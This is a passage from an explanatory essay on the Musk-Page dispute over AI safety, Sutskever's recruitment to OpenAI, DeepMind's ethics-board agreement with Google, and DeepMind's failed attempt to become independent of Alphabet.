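Tegmark describes Page as an optimist who also worried that fear of AI would delay a good future or lead the military to take over the technology. His account is the kindest to Page of the four, though he had no obvious reason to flatter Page, since Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. Musk's testimony partly supports Tegmark's account. According to Roytburg, Musk told the jury that Page had predicted AI would bring utopia.

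Page may have expected machines to treat people well and also thought that, if they didn't, the survival of intelligence would matter more than the survival of our species. Some philosophers seriously defend the idea that a conscious machine would matter morally as much as a person. But even on the most charitable reading, Page was almost certain that things would go well, which made him a poor choice to decide whether an AGI was safe enough to switch on.

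Page has not given his side. Financiarul's *Dezvaluirea care zguduie Silicon Valley*, a Romanian report on the trial, says he had not commented on Musk's testimony, which was the first time Musk had told the story under oath. Page once said in a public interview that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Their friendship may have led Page to argue more freely than he would have in a meeting at Google. Late-night talk at a party is also weak evidence of how he would have run a laboratory.

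The quarrel also supports a different fear from the one in most of the letters. Musk accused Page of not caring enough whether people stayed in charge of the world, rather than of wanting to rule it himself. A rival laboratory could stop Page from having the only AGI, but it couldn't make Google's AGI any safer.

### The date of the argument

Musk testified that the conversation took place in 2015, and *The New York Times* dates the party to July of that year. Isaacson places the argument at a birthday party in 2013. The two men may have had the argument more than once. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that he used to stay at Page's house and talk with him about AI safety late into the night.

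Both dates cast doubt on Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of the insult. If Page said it in July 2015, the plan for OpenAI was already under way, since Musk had agreed to Altman's detailed proposal on 24 June. If Page said it in 2013, Musk waited two years to act on it, and then acted when Altman wrote to him. Musk also told the jury that he had come up with the idea for OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's letter.

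The insult is better understood as the most memorable moment in a disagreement that lasted years. Musk's call to Hassabis at the end of 2013 shows that he already distrusted Page with AI, regardless of which party the insult was made at. That distrust helps explain why he said yes to Altman so quickly.

### How Sutskever's recruitment ended the friendship

In pre-trial testimony on 26 September 2025, Musk gave a different reason for his break with Page, saying that recruiting Sutskever "was what actually caused Larry Page to stop being friends with me". Sutskever had changed his mind several times about leaving Google for OpenAI. Page, Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him, and Page stopped speaking to Musk after Sutskever chose OpenAI. Musk confirmed that they were still not speaking ten years later, PC Gamer reports.

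Musk has given two reasons for the end of his friendship with Page. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson that Page's insult was the last straw. That November he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the friendship broke over OpenAI, and that Sutskever's recruitment was the key moment. He gave both reasons again at the trial, where he testified that Page "refused to speak to me ever again" after Sutskever left Google.

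The two reasons don't contradict each other. Musk says the insult led him to start OpenAI and the recruitment led Page to cut him off. Reports of the trial tend to conflate them. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, for example, describes a falling-out over AI safety as one of his main motives for co-founding OpenAI. But by Musk's own account, he and Page were still friends when he began to plan it, and the falling-out came in December, when Sutskever committed to OpenAI. In 2016, after the two men had stopped talking, *Fortune* still put them on a list of business leaders who were secretly best friends.

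The recruitment is weak evidence of what Google would have done with an AGI, because Page had lost a prominent researcher to a friend and would probably have been angry even if Sutskever had left to work on search engines. But according to Musk, Hassabis joined Google's founders in trying to keep Sutskever, who worked at Google Brain and not for Hassabis. Hassabis sided with Google against an outside competitor, which may have led OpenAI's founders to see him and Google as a single opponent.

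Musk had been one of the few people outside Google who could argue with Page as a friend about the dangers of AI. The break ended that influence just as Musk was founding OpenAI, which he did because he thought Page needed restraining.

### The ethics board and its only meeting

The ethics board that Google promised in 2014 was meant to give people outside Google's management, including Musk, a say over DeepMind's most powerful technology. Isaacson and *The New York Times* both describe a board meeting at SpaceX in 2015, which the newspaper dates to August. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended with Page, Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, but the board never met again.

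Musk thought the oversight board was a sham. Sam Teller, his chief of staff at the time, told Isaacson that Musk came away believing Google's leaders had no intention of doing anything that would limit their power. The board had no public rules, Google chose when it met, and several of the people who attended were the managers it was supposed to restrain.

Hassabis felt that Musk had cheated him. Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they listened to its plans and "then used what they had heard to double-cross him". Hoffman was among the donors OpenAI named at its launch that December. Nando de Freitas may have been referring partly to this episode when he accused the founders of abusing DeepMind's openness.

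The dates support Hassabis on this point. If the meeting was in August, Musk attended it about seven weeks after agreeing to Altman's plan for a competing laboratory. It is unknown whether he told anyone there, but Hassabis's anger suggests that he didn't. Musk could answer that he went to find out whether the board was serious and gave up on it only when he saw that it wasn't. He was probably right that the board was weak, but he then weakened it further, because a board is unlikely to meet again when one of its members has started a competitor and another is paying for it.

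Another safeguard became public only in 2019, in an article in *1843*, a magazine from the publishers of *The Economist*. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Under the agreement, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The members' names were secret, but they were rumoured to include all three of DeepMind's founders.

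It isn't clear whether this was the board that met at SpaceX, whose outside members were gone within months, or a second, more powerful board about which the public knew almost nothing. The evidence for the board's strength comes from someone familiar with the deal who considered it solid protection, and nobody has tested the contract in court.

Taken at face value, the contract gives less reason to fear Google and more reason to fear Hassabis. It would have taken the decision away from Page and given it to a small secret panel on which Hassabis probably sat. If the three founders had been its only members, he would have needed just one of the other two to agree with him.

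But if Google had broken the agreement, the board would have had to win a lawsuit, which would have taken months, against a company that already had AGI. The AGI would have been running in Google's data centres, where Google's engineers could have copied it or shut it down. The agreement would have worked better if AGI had arrived slowly than in a hard takeoff.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

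DeepMind's leaders evidently didn't think the agreement was enough, because they spent years trying to free the company from Google's control. Parmy Olson, who first reported the effort in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 and wrote about it again in her book *Supremacy* (2024), traces it to the creation of Alphabet in 2015, which seemed to offer DeepMind a chance to become a separate company. In 2017 its leaders told the staff about the plan at a company retreat in Scotland.

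They wanted, among other options, a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single corporate entity should control the powerful AI they were trying to build, as an extract from Olson's report in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) explains. Another option was a partial spin-out, in which DeepMind would have become a company of its own with Google keeping a share, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

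Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told the staff on a video call, and said that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how it was used. These details come from one newspaper's unnamed sources, and Slashdot and Singh both rely on that newspaper. But Hassabis was speaking to the whole staff, so many people could have contradicted the report if it had been wrong.

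The arrangements that DeepMind had, wanted and finally got would have put different people in charge of an AGI:

| Arrangement | Who would have decided | Protection against Hassabis | Protection against Google's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subsidiary | Google's managers | Strong | None |
| The 2014 agreement | A secret panel, probably including DeepMind's founders | Weak, if the founders dominated it | Good on paper |
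| The independence DeepMind wanted | The directors of a new organisation | Depends on who appointed them | Good, if DeepMind could pay for its own computers |
| The board announced in 2021 | Mostly Google executives | Strong | Very weak |

Under the third arrangement, an independent DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers for years, because it had no source of income outside Alphabet that could cover its spending. Google could have set conditions on that support. OpenAI later took billions of dollars from Microsoft while remaining legally separate, and Microsoft asked for a lot in return.

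Nobody at OpenAI could have known in 2015 that this effort would take place or fail. By late 2017 they could have heard of it, since hundreds of people at DeepMind knew, and gossip from DeepMind was reaching Zilis by February 2018. None of the published letters mentions the plan. Either the founders heard about it and missed the best evidence available on what Hassabis thought about power, or they were warning one another about him without knowing that he was trying to take AGI out of Google's control.

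### What the failure shows about Hassabis and Google

Hassabis's attempt to get free of Google can be viewed with suspicion, because Google was the only organisation that could overrule him. Sutskever and Brockman had judged Musk's plans for OpenAI by their structure, not his intentions, and Hassabis's plans should be judged the same way. A nonprofit structure with strong outside directors would have limited his power, but if he had chosen the directors himself, he would have been more powerful than before.

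The outcome of Hassabis's bid for independence is more informative than his motive. He wanted independence for years but couldn't get it, even though he had a signed agreement about AGI to bargain with and led a laboratory that Google badly wanted to keep. If he couldn't negotiate a change of legal structure with his employer, he was unlikely to have seized sole control of an AGI from it, unless the AGI itself had given him the means. When he lost, he stayed and announced the result to his staff.

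DeepMind's founders, the people Musk feared most, agreed with him that Google shouldn't have sole control of AGI. They knew the company from the inside and had become rich from selling DeepMind to it.

Google had ordinary business reasons to refuse, so its refusal doesn't show that Page or anyone else there planned to dominate the world. Alphabet had paid for DeepMind's research since 2014 and in 2019 wrote off a debt of more than a billion pounds that DeepMind owed it. Any owner would hesitate to give such a company away just as its work was becoming valuable. But the fear of Google doesn't depend on a plan to dominate. A company that keeps control of its laboratory for business reasons would still control any AGI the laboratory built.

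Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, before the company ended the talks. His successor, Sundar Pichai, had never voiced Page's view that favoring humans was speciesist, yet Google still kept control of DeepMind. This suggests that Musk put too much weight on Page's opinions. A chief executive who cared deeply about human survival would have had much the same incentive to keep control, although such a person might have used it better.

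Later events also suggest that Google would have had control. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons, and a dispute over defence contracts at DeepMind continued into 2026, even though the terms of the 2014 sale had ruled out military use. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge without the title and reports directly to Pichai. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reports that employees saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California.

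Hassabis announced the change with Pichai and may have wanted it. The change also came more than ten years after the founders' first letters, so it is poor evidence of how much power he had in 2015. But when Musk wrote in December 2018 that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands, Hassabis was still trying to persuade Alphabet to let him decide what happened to his laboratory's work.
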